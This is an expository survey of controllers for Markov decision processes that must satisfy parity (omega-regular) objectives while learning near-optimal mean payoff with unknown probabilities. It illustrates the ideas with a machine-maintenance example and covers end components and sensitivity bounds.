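# Controllers with parity guarantees and near-optimal mean payoff in Markov decision processes with unknown probabilities

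## The control problem and the concepts it needs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It has a finite set of states. In each state a controller picks an action, and the next state is then drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on the state and the action. The model dates from the 1950s, and two branches of computer science now use it for different purposes. Researchers in verification want a controller that provably meets a logical requirement, and they usually assume the probabilities are known. Researchers in reinforcement learning start without knowing the probabilities and look for a controller that earns as much reward as possible.

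*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) combines the two aims. The controller is given neither the probabilities nor the rewards. It must meet a requirement on its infinite behaviour even though it is still learning, and its long-run average reward should end up close to the best possible.

For safety requirements ("never enter a bad state"), combining the guarantee with learning is fairly easy. One can compute the safe actions, delete the others, and run any learning method on what remains. Křetínský and colleagues point out that this two-phase method fails for more general requirements. This is because no single action violates a rule such as "service the machine again and again". A controller can delay service for a day or a year and still comply, as long as it does not delay it forever.

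### A machine-maintenance example

A machine has four states: work, repair, service and idle. In the work state, the controller has four actions, two of which have uncertain outcomes. The numbers x and p lie strictly between 0 and 1. The priorities in the second column encode the maintenance requirement.

| State | Priority | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | 1 | *slow* | work | 0.6 |
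| work | 1 | *fast* | work, with probability x | 1 |
| | | | repair, with probability 1 − x | 0 |
| work | 1 | *service* | service, with probability p | 0 |
| | | | work, with probability 1 − p | 0 |
| work | 1 | *rest* | idle | 0 |
| repair | 1 | (only one) | work | 0 |
| service | 0 | (only one) | work | 0 |
| idle | 2 | *stay* | idle | 0 |
| idle | 2 | *return* | work | 0 |

A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is the controller's rule for choosing actions. It maps the history so far (states, actions and rewards) to the next action or to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless strategy, such as "at work, always play *slow*", uses only the current state.

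Other strategies need memory. "Play *slow* 99 times, then *service* once, then start over" needs a counter with 100 values. It is a finite-memory strategy because a machine with finitely many internal states can carry it out. If the gaps between service attempts keep growing, to 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000, no finite counter is enough and the strategy needs infinite memory. Křetínský and colleagues define strategies with memory formally using a Mealy machine, which consists of a set of memory values, a rule for updating the memory after each step and a rule for choosing the action from the memory and the current state.

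A strategy and an MDP together produce a random infinite sequence of states, called a run. The probability of a finite history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these products determine the probabilities of sets of runs. A single run can have probability zero even though each of its steps has positive probability.

### From a requirement to priorities

A parity objective assigns a priority to each state, and a run satisfies the objective if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, the requirement "service infinitely often" can be encoded by assigning priority 0 to the state service and priority 1 to every other state. A run that visits service infinitely often succeeds because the smallest recurring priority is 0, while a run that visits it only finitely often fails because only priority 1 recurs. Requirements of this type are called Büchi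 objectives.

In the example, the owner may also retire the machine for good, which is why idle has priority 2. If a run eventually stays idle forever, 2 is the only priority that appears infinitely often, and it is even. If the machine keeps returning to work, priority 1 also appears infinitely often and overrides 2, so the run must also keep returning to service to satisfy the parity objective. A run therefore satisfies the objective exactly when it visits service infinitely often or eventually stays idle forever.

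Some texts use the largest priority instead of the smallest, including *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), a textbook on games and MDPs. Subtracting each priority from an even number at least as large as all of them converts one convention to the other. With 2 as that number, service gets 2, work and repair keep 1, and idle gets 0. The largest new priority seen infinitely often is then even on exactly the runs where the smallest original one is even.

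A requirement can also depend on the past, such as "every breakdown is eventually followed by a service". A two-state automaton can track this by switching to "owed" when the run visits repair and to "clear" when it visits service. Pairing each machine state with each automaton state gives at most eight combined states. Pairs with "owed" get priority 1, and pairs with "clear" get priority 0. A run then fails only if it stays in "owed" forever from some point on, which means that some breakdown is never followed by a service.

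An omega-regular specification is any requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, and every such specification reduces to a parity objective in this way. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (2010) uses the same reduction with rewards added, which gives an MDP with both a parity objective and a long-run average reward.

### The long-run average reward

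The mean payoff of a run is the long-run average of its rewards r₁, r₂, and so on, taken as a lower limit:

MP = lim inf (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows.

The definition uses the lower limit because the averages may not converge. Suppose the controller alternates forever between stretches of *slow* and stretches of idling, each ten times as long as the one before. The average is about 0.55 at the end of each *slow* stretch and about 0.05 at the end of each idle stretch, so the lower limit gives the run a mean payoff of about 0.05. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) defines mean payoff with the upper limit, which would give the same run about 0.55.

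What does *fast* earn in the long run? Suppose the controller plays it at every visit to work, and consider the stretch from one visit to the next. With probability x the stretch lasts one step and earns 1. With probability 1 − x it lasts two steps, into repair and back, and earns nothing. An average stretch therefore earns x and lasts x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x steps. The stretches are independent of each other, so by the law of large numbers almost every run has the mean payoff

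x/(2 − x).

The same number follows from the share of time the machine spends in each state. The machine works during a fraction 1/(2 − x) of all steps, and each of those steps earns x on average. The ergodic theorem, which Bertrand and colleagues use for the general case, guarantees that long-run averages converge to values computed this way.

*Fast* has a higher long-run average reward than *slow* when x/(2 − x) > 0.6, which simplifies to x > 0.75. A controller that compared only immediate rewards would set the threshold at 0.6, because one use of *fast* earns x on average. This threshold is too low because it ignores repair time. At x = 0.7, repairs reduce the long-run average of *fast* to 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, so *slow* is better. At x = 0.9, *fast* is better, with an average of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

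Mixing the two does not help. If the controller plays *fast* on a share f of its visits to work and *slow* on the rest, it averages

(0.6(1 − f) + fx)/(1 + f(1 − x)),

and this always lies between 0.6 and x/(2 − x). The remaining actions earn nothing, so the best mean payoff in the example is the larger of 0.6 and x/(2 − x).

Neither parity nor mean payoff depends on any finite beginning of the run, which matters a great deal for learning. The first k rewards contribute at most k/n to the average over n steps, and this vanishes as n grows. A controller can thus experiment for a million steps without lowering its mean payoff. This is convenient for the theory, but it is also a limitation of the criterion, because a controller that takes ten years to settle on the right action scores the same as one that takes a minute.

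### Every run, almost every run, most runs

A strategy satisfies the parity objective surely if every run that the transition graph allows under that strategy satisfies the objective. It satisfies the objective almost surely if the satisfying runs together have probability 1. Almost-sure satisfaction therefore permits runs that violate the objective, as long as their total probability is zero.

In the machine example, such runs arise when the controller plays *service* at every visit to work. The probability that n attempts in a row fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so with probability 1 the machine reaches service infinitely often. But the graph also contains the run on which every attempt fails. That run stays at work forever, so it has only priority 1 and violates the objective. The strategy therefore satisfies parity almost surely but not surely. To satisfy parity surely, the controller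 needs a strategy that works whatever the random outcomes. Here it can play *rest* and then stay idle forever, which satisfies parity on every run but earns nothing.

Sure satisfaction ignores the probabilities and treats chance as an adversary. In *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017) interpret the same MDP both as a random process and as a two-player game. In the game version of the maintenance example, the opponent can refuse every request for service.

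A sure guarantee depends on fewer assumptions than an almost-sure one, because it needs only the transition graph to be right. It still holds if p drifts towards zero over the years, or if one failed attempt makes the next failure more likely, whereas an almost-sure guarantee may not. If p is fixed and the attempts are independent, the sure version may seem unnecessary, since the all-failures run has probability zero.

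For the reward there is a similar choice. The usual target is the expected mean payoff, an average over all runs. An expected value can hide a lot. A controller that tosses a fair coin once and then either plays *slow* forever or idles forever has an expected mean payoff of 0.3, yet no run of it earns 0.3. A stricter target is a value that the run itself reaches with high probability. It takes two parameters: ε (epsilon) is the permitted loss of mean payoff, and γ (gamma) is the permitted probability of losing more than that. In symbols,

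P(MP ≥ best − ε) ≥ 1 − γ.

With x = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a run's long-run average must be at least about 0.77 with probability at least 99 percent. An expected loss of 0.05 would not be enough, because it could mean a loss of 0.5 on one run in ten and no loss on the others.

The two targets are still related. In the example, no strategy exceeds the best mean payoff with positive probability, so runs with a high payoff cannot offset runs with a low one. By Markov's inequality, an expected loss of at most ε times γ, which is 0.0005 with the numbers above, therefore implies the high-probability guarantee.

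### End components

Both objectives depend on a run's long-run behavior, so it helps to know where a run can stay forever. An end component is a set of states, with a choice of actions for each, such that none of the chosen actions can lead outside the set and the controller can get from every state in the set to every other using only these actions. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes it more loosely as a set of states in which the system can remain forever.

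The state work, with the action *slow*, is an end component by itself. Work and repair together form another if the controller uses *fast*. Repair alone is not an end component because the machine leaves it after one step.

Almost every run settles in an end component, whatever the strategy. *Revelations* (2024) calls this, together with a converse, the fundamental theorem of end components, and credits it to a 1997 work by Luca de Alfaro. Let X be the set of states that a run visits infinitely often, and consider the actions it uses infinitely often in those states. Suppose one of these actions could lead outside X. Each use then leaves X with probability at least some fixed q > 0, so the probability of n uses in a row without an exit is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero. With infinitely many uses, the run therefore leaves X infinitely often with probability 1. Since only finitely many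 states lie outside X, the run visits one of them infinitely often, but that state would then belong to X, which is a contradiction. So with probability 1 none of these actions can lead outside X, which is the first condition for an end component. The second condition, that every state of X can be reached from every other, holds because the run itself keeps travelling between them. In the example, a controller that keeps playing *fast* forever will almost surely keep returning to repair.

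Conversely, if the controller picks at random among an end component's chosen actions, it visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1. This satisfies parity almost surely exactly when the component's smallest priority is even. An end component is good if its smallest priority is even, and weakly good if it contains a good one. To satisfy parity almost surely, a strategy has to settle in good end components with probability 1.

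Nine sets of states in the example form end components:

- Work alone and work with repair have smallest priority 1 and contain no good end component. A controller that works forever, slow or fast, ends up in one of them and violates parity, however much it earns.
- Work with idle, and work with repair and idle, also have smallest priority 1. They contain idle alone, which is good because its only priority is 2, so they are weakly good.
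- The other five are good: idle alone, and the four sets that contain both work and service.

One of those four sets contains every state in the example. The controller can reach each of the other states from work, and each of them leads back to work. Since the smallest priority is also 0, the entire machine is one good end component, so the controller can never make an irreversible mistake by trying something out.

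There can be exponentially many end components, but one rarely has to list them. If two of them share a state, their union is also an end component. Each end component therefore lies in exactly one maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains), and each state belongs to at most one maximal end component. Bertrand and colleagues give a simple polynomial-time algorithm for finding the maximal end components. It splits the transition graph into its strongly connected parts. Any part without an exit is a maximal end component. The algorithm removes it, along with every state from which the controller cannot be certain of avoiding it, and repeats on the rest.

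Irreversible mistakes become possible once there is more than one maximal end component. Suppose a repair could fail and send the machine to a scrapyard that it never leaves. The scrapyard would then be its own maximal end component, work, service and idle would form another, and repair would belong to neither. A controller that used *fast* to learn x would risk sending the machine to the scrapyard.

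Both conditions in the definition of an end component depend only on the support, the set of transitions with non-zero probability, and not on the probabilities' values. If x falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the mean payoff of *fast* drops from 0.82 to 0.05, but the end components stay the same. They change only if a transition appears or disappears. If x were 1, for instance, the machine would never break down, and repair would no longer belong to the large end component.

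### The problem statement

The controller knows the states, the actions, the priorities and the support. It also knows the minimum transition probability π_min, a positive number such that every non-zero transition probability is at least that large. It does not know the probabilities themselves, nor the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. While it acts, it observes each state and each reward. Given ε and γ, the task is to find one strategy that achieves the following for every choice of probabilities and rewards compatible with this knowledge:

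- The run satisfies the parity objective, either surely or almost surely, depending on the version of the problem.
- With probability at least 1 − γ, the mean payoff is within ε of the best.

In an environment that is a single end component, "best" means the highest expected mean payoff that a controller with full knowledge could reach or approach while keeping the same parity guarantee. For the machine, this is still the larger of 0.6 and x/(2 − x), because the controller can make its service trips so rare that they barely lower the average.

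The problem is hard because a single strategy, chosen before the environment is known, has to work in every compatible environment. Always playing *slow* between service trips is right if x = 0.6 but loses about 0.22 if x = 0.9, while always playing *fast* is right if x = 0.9 but loses about 0.17 if x = 0.6. No fixed ratio of the two comes within 0.05 of the best in both cases. The strategy therefore has to learn, meaning that its later actions must depend on earlier observations.

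Rewards are easier to learn than probabilities. Each transition always gives the same reward, so a single observation is enough. Probabilities can only be estimated, and any finite set of trials can give a misleading estimate. Even with x = 0.9, there is a one in ten billion chance that the first ten uses of *fast* all end in repair. The allowance γ covers such cases.

Knowing the support exactly is a strong assumption. It lets the controller solve parity as a graph problem before taking a step, so only the payoff depends on data. Křetínský and colleagues consider the assumption natural in several situations: the system may be underspecified, someone may already have observed its qualitative behaviour, or the engineers may distrust the probability values they have. The support also determines the states from which no strategy can guarantee parity, and the 2018 paper removes those states in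 advance. The machine has no such states, since idle is at most two steps away from every state.

The bound π_min lets the controller compute, before it starts, how many attempts at service are enough to succeed with a given probability. The support alone establishes that an attempt can succeed, but not whether success is likely to take ten attempts or ten million. If π_min is 0.05, the probability that 90 attempts in a row all fail is less than 1 percent, whatever the true p is. Without the bound, no finite number of attempts would be enough for all compatible environments at once.

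For a single objective in a known MDP, requiring a guarantee "for every γ > 0" is often equivalent to requiring it "with probability 1", but the two can differ once a second requirement must hold on every run. Gaba shows this for window mean payoff, a stricter objective under which the average must, from some time on, recover to a threshold within a bounded number of steps. The maintenance example shows how a sure requirement can have this effect. A controller that must satisfy parity on every run cannot keep trying for service indefinitely, because on one possible run every attempt fails. If attempts keep failing, it must eventually stop trying and go idle, and the mean payoff on those runs is zero. Trying for longer can make this outcome arbitrarily unlikely, but not impossible.

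## Up to 2011: parity with probability 1 when the probabilities are known

A learning controller cannot do better in the long run than one that knows every probability and reward from the start, so the target is the best that a fully informed controller can achieve. Such a controller must satisfy parity with probability 1, and its mean payoff should be as high as possible.

In the maintenance machine with x = 0.8 and p = 0.5, *fast* earns 0.8/1.2, or about 0.667, per step and *slow* earns 0.6, so the best mean payoff without the maintenance requirement is about 0.667. A controller that plays *fast* forever earns this much but never services the machine. A controller that services it loses time on every trip, but these trips need not lower the long-run mean payoff, for a reason that applies to every good end component.

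### Alternating between payoff and parity

Let the controller repeat a fixed round. It works fast for K steps and then attempts *service* until an attempt succeeds. With p = 0.5 the attempts take two steps on average, and the return from service to work takes one more. A round therefore earns about 0.667K in about K + 3 steps, which gives a mean payoff of

0.667K/(K + 3).

(The K steps sometimes end in repair, which adds a step that the formula leaves out.) With probability 1 every round ends with a visit to service, so parity holds almost surely.

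| K | Mean payoff | Shortfall from 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.513 | 0.154 |
| 100 | 0.647 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.665 | 0.002 |

The shortfall is about 2/(K + 3). It gets as small as one likes but is never zero, so no fixed K reaches 0.667.

A growing K does reach it. Let the controller work fast for one step in the first round, two in the second, and i in round i. After m rounds it has spent m(m + 1)/2 steps on fast work and about 3m on service, so its average so far is about

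0.667(m + 1)/(m + 7).

That is 0.629 after 100 rounds and 0.663 after 1,000, and the limit is 0.667. The machine still gets one service per round, and there are infinitely many rounds.

Mean payoff is a lower limit, so the average must not keep dipping in the middle of rounds, and a long streak of failed service attempts would cause such a dip. In round i, the first i attempts all fail with probability 1/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to 1. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. So with probability 1, from some round on, service takes at most i attempts in round i. The run is about i²/2 steps long by then, so the dips shrink to zero.

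### The argument for any good end component

Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, prove the general statement with the same kind of alternation, here between two memoryless strategies. One maximises the expected mean payoff and ignores the priorities. The other reaches with probability 1 a state that has the smallest priority, which is even because the component is good.

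The best expected mean payoff, v*, is the same from every state of the component, because the controller can reach any state from any other with probability 1 and the rewards on the way do not affect the long-run average.

In round i the controller first travels to the smallest priority and notes how many steps k the trip took. It then plays the payoff strategy for a stretch that meets two conditions:

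- The stretch lasts at least i times k steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the trip then lowers the round's average by at most 1/i.
- The stretch is long enough for its own average to be at least v* − 1/i with probability at least 1 − 1/i. Such a length exists because under the payoff strategy the averages converge to v* on almost every run.

Together these give a round with an average of at least v* − 2/i, with probability at least 1 − 1/i. (Chatterjee and Doyen also allow negative rewards, which turns the 2 into a 3.)

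The 2011 proof is not careful enough in the step from single rounds to the whole run. The failure probabilities 1/i have an infinite sum, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma does not rule out infinitely many bad rounds. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) gives a closely related construction in full. There, stretch j fails with probability at most 1/2ʲ, and these bounds have a finite sum. Stretch j is also long enough to outweigh, by a factor of 2ʲ, both all the earlier stretches and the first steps of the next one, where the average has not yet settled. The same choice of lengths completes the 2011 proof.

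So inside a good end component, the best mean payoff with parity equals the best mean payoff without it. This equality depends on the criterion as much as on the component. If the criterion gave early rewards more weight, the first service trips would permanently lower the score.

### How much memory this takes

The growing rounds need an unbounded counter. Chatterjee and Doyen show that the controller may need infinite memory to satisfy parity and achieve a mean payoff of *at least* a given number with probability 1, but that finite memory is enough when the mean payoff must be *strictly more* than that number, provided the task is possible.

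In the machine, the controller can earn more than 0.65 by using fixed rounds with K = 150, which give about 0.654. This works because a strict threshold always leaves a gap below v*, and some fixed K gives a payoff in that gap. The threshold "at least 0.667" leaves no gap, so no fixed K meets it.

No finite-memory strategy reaches the optimal average. Such a strategy turns the machine into a Markov chain with finitely many states. If the chain keeps returning to service, it spends a fixed positive share of its time on service trips, which lowers the average by a fixed amount. If it stops returning, it has to retire the machine to satisfy parity, and it earns nothing. The shortfall would remain without randomness. If every attempt at service succeeded and *slow* were the only way to work, K slow steps per round would earn 0.6K/(K + 2), which is below its limit of 0.6 for every K.

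For a near-optimal payoff, the controller does not even need a counter. Suppose it flips a biased coin at every visit to work, attempts service with probability q and works fast otherwise. Its mean payoff is then

0.8(1 − q)/(1.2 + 0.3q),

or about 0.658 for q = 0.01. Chatterjee and colleagues use the same device in general: give every action of the component a tiny probability, accept a small loss, and then let the tiny probabilities shrink over time to remove the loss.

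*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* contains a version in which the phases have fixed lengths. In each round, the controller tries to reach the smallest priority for n steps, where n is the number of states, and then plays to maximize mean payoff whether or not it reached that priority. Each round reaches it with probability at least some fixed α > 0, so k consecutive rounds all fail with probability at most (1 − α)ᵏ, and parity holds with probability 1. The total loss is at most 2ε if the payoff phase is long enough, which requires at least n/ε steps when rewards are at most 1.

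The same paper also shows that if a deterministic finite-memory strategy reaches v* exactly in a good end component, some deterministic memoryless strategy does too. For example, if idling earned 0.7 per step, retiring the machine at once would be optimal. In the original machine, reaching v* requires infinite memory. A polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these two cases. When no deterministic memoryless strategy reaches v*, finding the best one is NP-complete in general.

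### Solving a whole MDP

An MDP may have many end components, good and bad, with chance partly deciding where a run settles. The full solution has four steps:

1. Find the maximal end components.
2. Look at the smallest priority in each. If it is even, the component is good. If it is odd, no good end component inside can contain a state with that priority, since the odd number would then be its smallest too. Delete those states and every action that might lead to one, find the maximal end components of what remains, and repeat.
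3. Compute the best mean payoff of each good component found, ignoring the priorities.
4. Maximise the expected value of the component in which the run settles.

Step 2 ends quickly because each repetition deletes at least one state. Chatterjee and Doyen search by priority instead. For each even number 2i, they find the maximal end components among the states with priority 2i or more, and keep those that contain a state with priority exactly 2i.

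For the maintenance machine, step 2 stops immediately, since the whole machine is one end component with smallest priority 0. Now suppose we remove the action *service*. Work, repair and idle still form an end component, but its smallest priority is 1. Deleting work and repair leaves only idle, and also removes the action *return*, which leads to work. Idle alone has priority 2 and is good, with a mean payoff of 0. The controller may still work fast for a million steps, but it must eventually leave the machine idle forever. The best mean payoff with parity has therefore dropped from 0.667 to 0. Requiring parity does not lower the best mean payoff inside a good end component, but it can reduce it to 0 in a component that is only weakly good.

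Step 3 is a linear programme, that is, a problem of maximising a linear formula under linear constraints. Its variables are the long-run shares of steps on which the controller plays each action. The shares must add up to 1, and the controller must enter each state as often as it leaves it. In the machine, let a, b and m be the shares of *slow*, *fast* and *service*. Each fast step leads to repair a fifth of the time, and each attempt at service succeeds half the time. Leaving out idling, which earns nothing, the programme is to maximise

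0.6a + 0.8b, subject to a + 1.2b + 1.5m = 1.

The solution is b = 0.833 and a = m = 0, with value 0.667. It contains no service, but the alternation argument shows that the controller can add the service trips without lowering the long-run mean payoff.

Before step 4, the algorithm removes every state from which the controller cannot reach a good component with probability 1, along with every action that could lead to such a state. Křetínský and colleagues point out that this takes polynomial time.

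To illustrate the choice in step 4, suppose there is also an action *trade-in* at work, which permanently swaps the machine for a second-hand one. The replacement's best mean payoff is 0.9 with probability 0.7 and 0.2 with probability 0.3. Each possible replacement is a separate good end component. Trading in has an expected value of 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.69, compared with 0.667 for keeping the old machine, so a controller that maximises expectation trades. In larger MDPs, a second linear programme makes these comparisons. It adds an option in every good end component to stay there and receive its best mean payoff, then computes the highest expected payoff from each state.

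The two linear programmes and the component searches take polynomial time. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* uses this approach to maximise expected mean payoff. Chatterjee and Doyen instead ask from which states the controller can satisfy parity and earn a mean payoff of at least ν, both with probability 1. They call a good component winning if its best mean payoff is at least ν. A run that settles anywhere else fails one of the two requirements with probability 1, so the task reduces to reaching a winning component, and the question can be decided in polynomial time. The previous bound, from a report by Gimbert, Oualhadj and Paul earlier that year, was polynomial space, which allows exponential running time.

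Replacing the mean-payoff condition with an energy condition, which Chatterjee and Doyen also study, makes the problem much harder. The energy condition requires that the running total of positive and negative rewards never fall below zero. A finite streak of bad luck can violate it, and every finite streak the graph allows has positive probability, so the controller must treat random outcomes as if an opponent chose them. The problem is then at least as hard as solving two-player parity games, for which nobody knew a polynomial algorithm at the time. Requiring parity on every run, rather than only with probability 1, leads to the same games.

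### Choosing among correct controllers

The 2010 work grew out of the engineering question of which controller is best on average when several satisfy a specification. Its main example is a controller that grants a shared resource to two clients. The controller must never grant the resource to both at once, and it must eventually grant every request. It earns one point per step for each client that is not waiting.

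One candidate alternates between the clients regardless of their requests. The other serves whichever client is asking and alternates only when both are asking. In the worst case, both clients ask at every step and each candidate earns 1 point per step, so a worst-case comparison does not distinguish them. If each client asks with probability one half at every step, the first candidate averages 1.5 points per step and the second about 1.67.

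The paper's software, QUASY, builds such controllers automatically. For a parity specification, it produces two finite machines, one for payoff and one for parity, and a counter to switch between them. In one set of experiments, it took half a second for two clients and 34 seconds for seven, which gave an MDP with 2,315 states. All the reported experiments used safety requirements, such as "grant every request within two steps". A finite controller is already optimal for such requirements, so the experiments did not test the growing counter.

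### A good average or a good run

The trade-in raised the expected mean payoff from 0.667 to 0.69, but three runs in ten end up with 0.2. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the owner wants. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) distinguishes expectation objectives from satisfaction objectives. An expectation objective concerns the average over many copies of a system, such as a large fleet of machines. A satisfaction objective concerns the individual run, and the goal is to maximise the probability that its mean payoff reaches a fixed threshold.

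The two can recommend different actions. For a threshold of 0.6, keeping the old machine succeeds with probability 1 and trading succeeds with probability 0.7, so the owner should keep it. For a threshold of 0.8, keeping it never succeeds, so the owner should trade.

Chatterjee and colleagues combine the two objectives by maximising the expected mean payoff among strategies whose mean payoff reaches a threshold with at least a given probability. Suppose at least 85 percent of runs must earn at least 0.6. If the controller trades with probability q, a run misses the threshold with probability 0.3q, so q can be at most one half. The best strategy therefore tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to trade, and its expected mean payoff is about 0.678.

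This strategy needs the coin and a memory of the result. If the controller tossed the coin again at every visit to work, it would eventually trade with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues give a similar example to show that the combined problem can require randomisation and memory even when a small error is acceptable.

The combination is simpler when the threshold must hold with probability 1. One then deletes the maximal end components whose best value is below the threshold and maximises the expectation in what remains. A threshold of 0.6 removes the poor replacement and the trade-in that might lead to it, and the answer is again 0.667.

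In all these cases the conflict arises because chance can send a run irreversibly to a better or a worse component, which cannot happen inside a single end component. There, the best strategy for expected payoff earns v* on almost every run, and no strategy earns more than v* with positive probability. The second claim follows from the share of steps on which a run uses each action. By the law of large numbers, on almost every run these shares come ever closer to satisfying the balance constraints of the linear programme in step 3, and v* is the most that any shares satisfying those constraints can earn.

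The highest probability of reaching a threshold is therefore 1 if the threshold is at most v*, and 0 if it is higher. A strategy whose expected mean payoff is v* must also have mean payoff v* on almost every run. If the component is good, the alternating strategy achieves this and also satisfies parity. If it is only weakly good, the controller can reach the best good component inside it with probability 1, and the same holds with that component's value in place of v*.

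## 2003 to 2012: how much a small error in the probabilities can cost

The methods for known probabilities remain useful to a controller that only has estimates, because it can compute an optimal strategy for the estimated model and play it in the real environment. If the model contains the right transitions with slightly wrong probabilities, the loss is small and has explicit bounds. But if the model omits a real transition or includes one that does not exist, the result can be completely wrong, however small the probability of that transition.

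The table shows what happens when the maintenance machine's controller plans with an estimate of x, the probability that *fast* succeeds. It leaves out service trips, which need not lower the mean payoff.

| True x | Estimated x | Payoff predicted by the model | Action chosen | Real payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.653 | *fast* | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.600 | *slow* | 0.600 | 0.067 |
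| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.613 | *fast* | 0.538 | 0.062 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.000 | *fast* | 0.538 | 0.062 |

In the first row the prediction is wrong by 0.014, but the controller still makes the right choice and loses no payoff. It loses payoff only when the estimate and the true x are on opposite sides of the 0.75 threshold. In the last row the controller has never observed a breakdown, so its model lacks that transition.

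### Why the payoff changes gradually

Sensitivity is easier to bound for discounted rewards, where the reward at step n has weight λ(1 − λ)ⁿ⁻¹ for some λ between 0 and 1. But the standard bound grows like 1/λ, so it tends to infinity as λ tends to 0, the limit that gives the mean payoff. Solan (2000), in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*, avoided this problem for two-player games, which include MDPs as the case where one player has no choices.

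Solan treats discounting as a probability λ of stopping at each step, so the discounted payoff is the expected reward at the step where the process stops. A formula of Freidlin and Wentzell gives the probability of stopping in a given state as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of products of transition probabilities, with no minus signs.

The long-run average of *fast* has this form. Writing b for the breakdown probability 1 − x, it is

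x/(1 + b).

If x and b each change by at most 5 percent, so do the numerator and the denominator, and the fraction changes by about 10 percent at most. This argument would fail if there were a minus sign, since raising the first term of 1.01 − 1 by 1 percent roughly doubles the result. The bound on the percentage change does not depend on λ, so it also holds in the limit, for the mean payoff.

The 2000 paper wrongly assumes that the payoff changes by no larger a percentage than a single probability does. If three probabilities are each 5 percent too high, their product is almost 16 percent too high. The continuity result still holds despite this error, and Solan's 2003 article, *Continuity of the Value of Competitive Markov Decision Processes*, gives a bound that grows with the number of states.

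To state it, take each transition's probabilities in the two models, divide the larger by the smaller and subtract 1. Let d be the largest result. If no probability is wrong by more than e, and all non-zero probabilities in both models are at least π_min, then d is at most e/π_min. Let V and V′ be the best mean payoffs in the two models, r and r′ their rewards (between 0 and 1), and |Q| the number of states. In the form in which Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024), in *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game*, restate it, the 2003 bound is

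|V − V′| ≤ 4|Q|d/(1 − 2|Q|d) + max |r − r′|,

as long as 2|Q|d is less than 1.

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, a paper published at a conference in 2012, extended the method to parity. Here V is the highest probability with which the controller can satisfy the parity objective. Inside a good end component this is 1 whatever the exact probabilities, but they matter when chance decides whether a run reaches one. Chatterjee gives reward 1 to states with even priority and 0 to the others, and gives each state its own discount factor. Removing the discounting one state at a time, in a suitable order, turns the discounted value into the parity probability. The bound does not depend on the discount factors, so it survives these limits:

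|V − V′| ≤ (1 + d)^(2|Q|) − 1.

The exponent is 2|Q| because each product in the numerator and the denominator has up to |Q| factors. The same argument gives this bound for the mean payoff when there is one common discount factor and the rewards are equal.

For a true x of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.79, the breakdown probability rises from 0.2 to 0.21, so d is 0.05. The value of *fast* changes by 0.014. Chatterjee's bound on this change is 1.05⁸ − 1, or about 0.48. Solan's bound is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, which is uninformative because every payoff lies between 0 and 1.

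### From a wrong value to a wrong strategy

These bounds compare the best payoffs in two models, but we need to know how well a controller's chosen strategy will do in the real one. Suppose the best payoffs in the two models differ by at most c, and so do the payoffs of any fixed memoryless strategy. Let σ be a memoryless strategy that is optimal in the estimated model.

1. In reality, σ earns at least its payoff in the estimated model minus c.
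2. Its payoff in the estimated model is the best possible there, which is at least the true best minus c.

So σ loses at most 2c. The two errors can add up when the model's value for the best action is too low and its value for another action is too high. If two actions are really worth 0.65 and 0.60, but their values in the model are 0.62 and 0.63, the controller picks the second and loses 0.05. Each value is off by only 0.03, and the best payoff in the model differs from the true best payoff by only 0.02.

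Step 1 needs σ to be memoryless so that σ and the model form a Markov chain with |Q| states. A strategy with k memory values can produce a chain with k|Q| states, for which the bound is weaker. This is no obstacle for mean payoff alone, because an MDP then always has an optimal memoryless strategy. In games where two players move simultaneously, near-optimal play may have to depend on the whole history. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) lists as an open problem whether one near-optimal strategy can work for all sufficiently close transition functions in such games, even when none of them adds a transition.

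Křetínský and colleagues combine Solan's bound and the factor of 2 in a lemma for learning controllers. For a total loss of at most ε, the best payoffs may differ by at most ε/2. The lemma allows reward errors of up to ε/4, which leaves ε/4 for the probabilities, and it requires

e ≤ ε · π_min/(24|Q|).

Then d is at most ε/(24|Q|), so 4|Q|d is at most ε/6 and 2|Q|d is less than 1/12. The first term of Solan's bound is therefore at most (ε/6)/(11/12) = 2ε/11, which is less than ε/4. If the two models have the same support, every deterministic memoryless strategy that is optimal in the estimated model then has an expected mean payoff within ε of the true optimum. A constant of 18 instead of 24 would be enough with Solan's bound, and 9 would be enough with Chatterjee's.

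The machine has four states. With π_min = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the permitted error is

0.05 · 0.2/(24 · 4) ≈ 0.0001.

### How cautious the bound is

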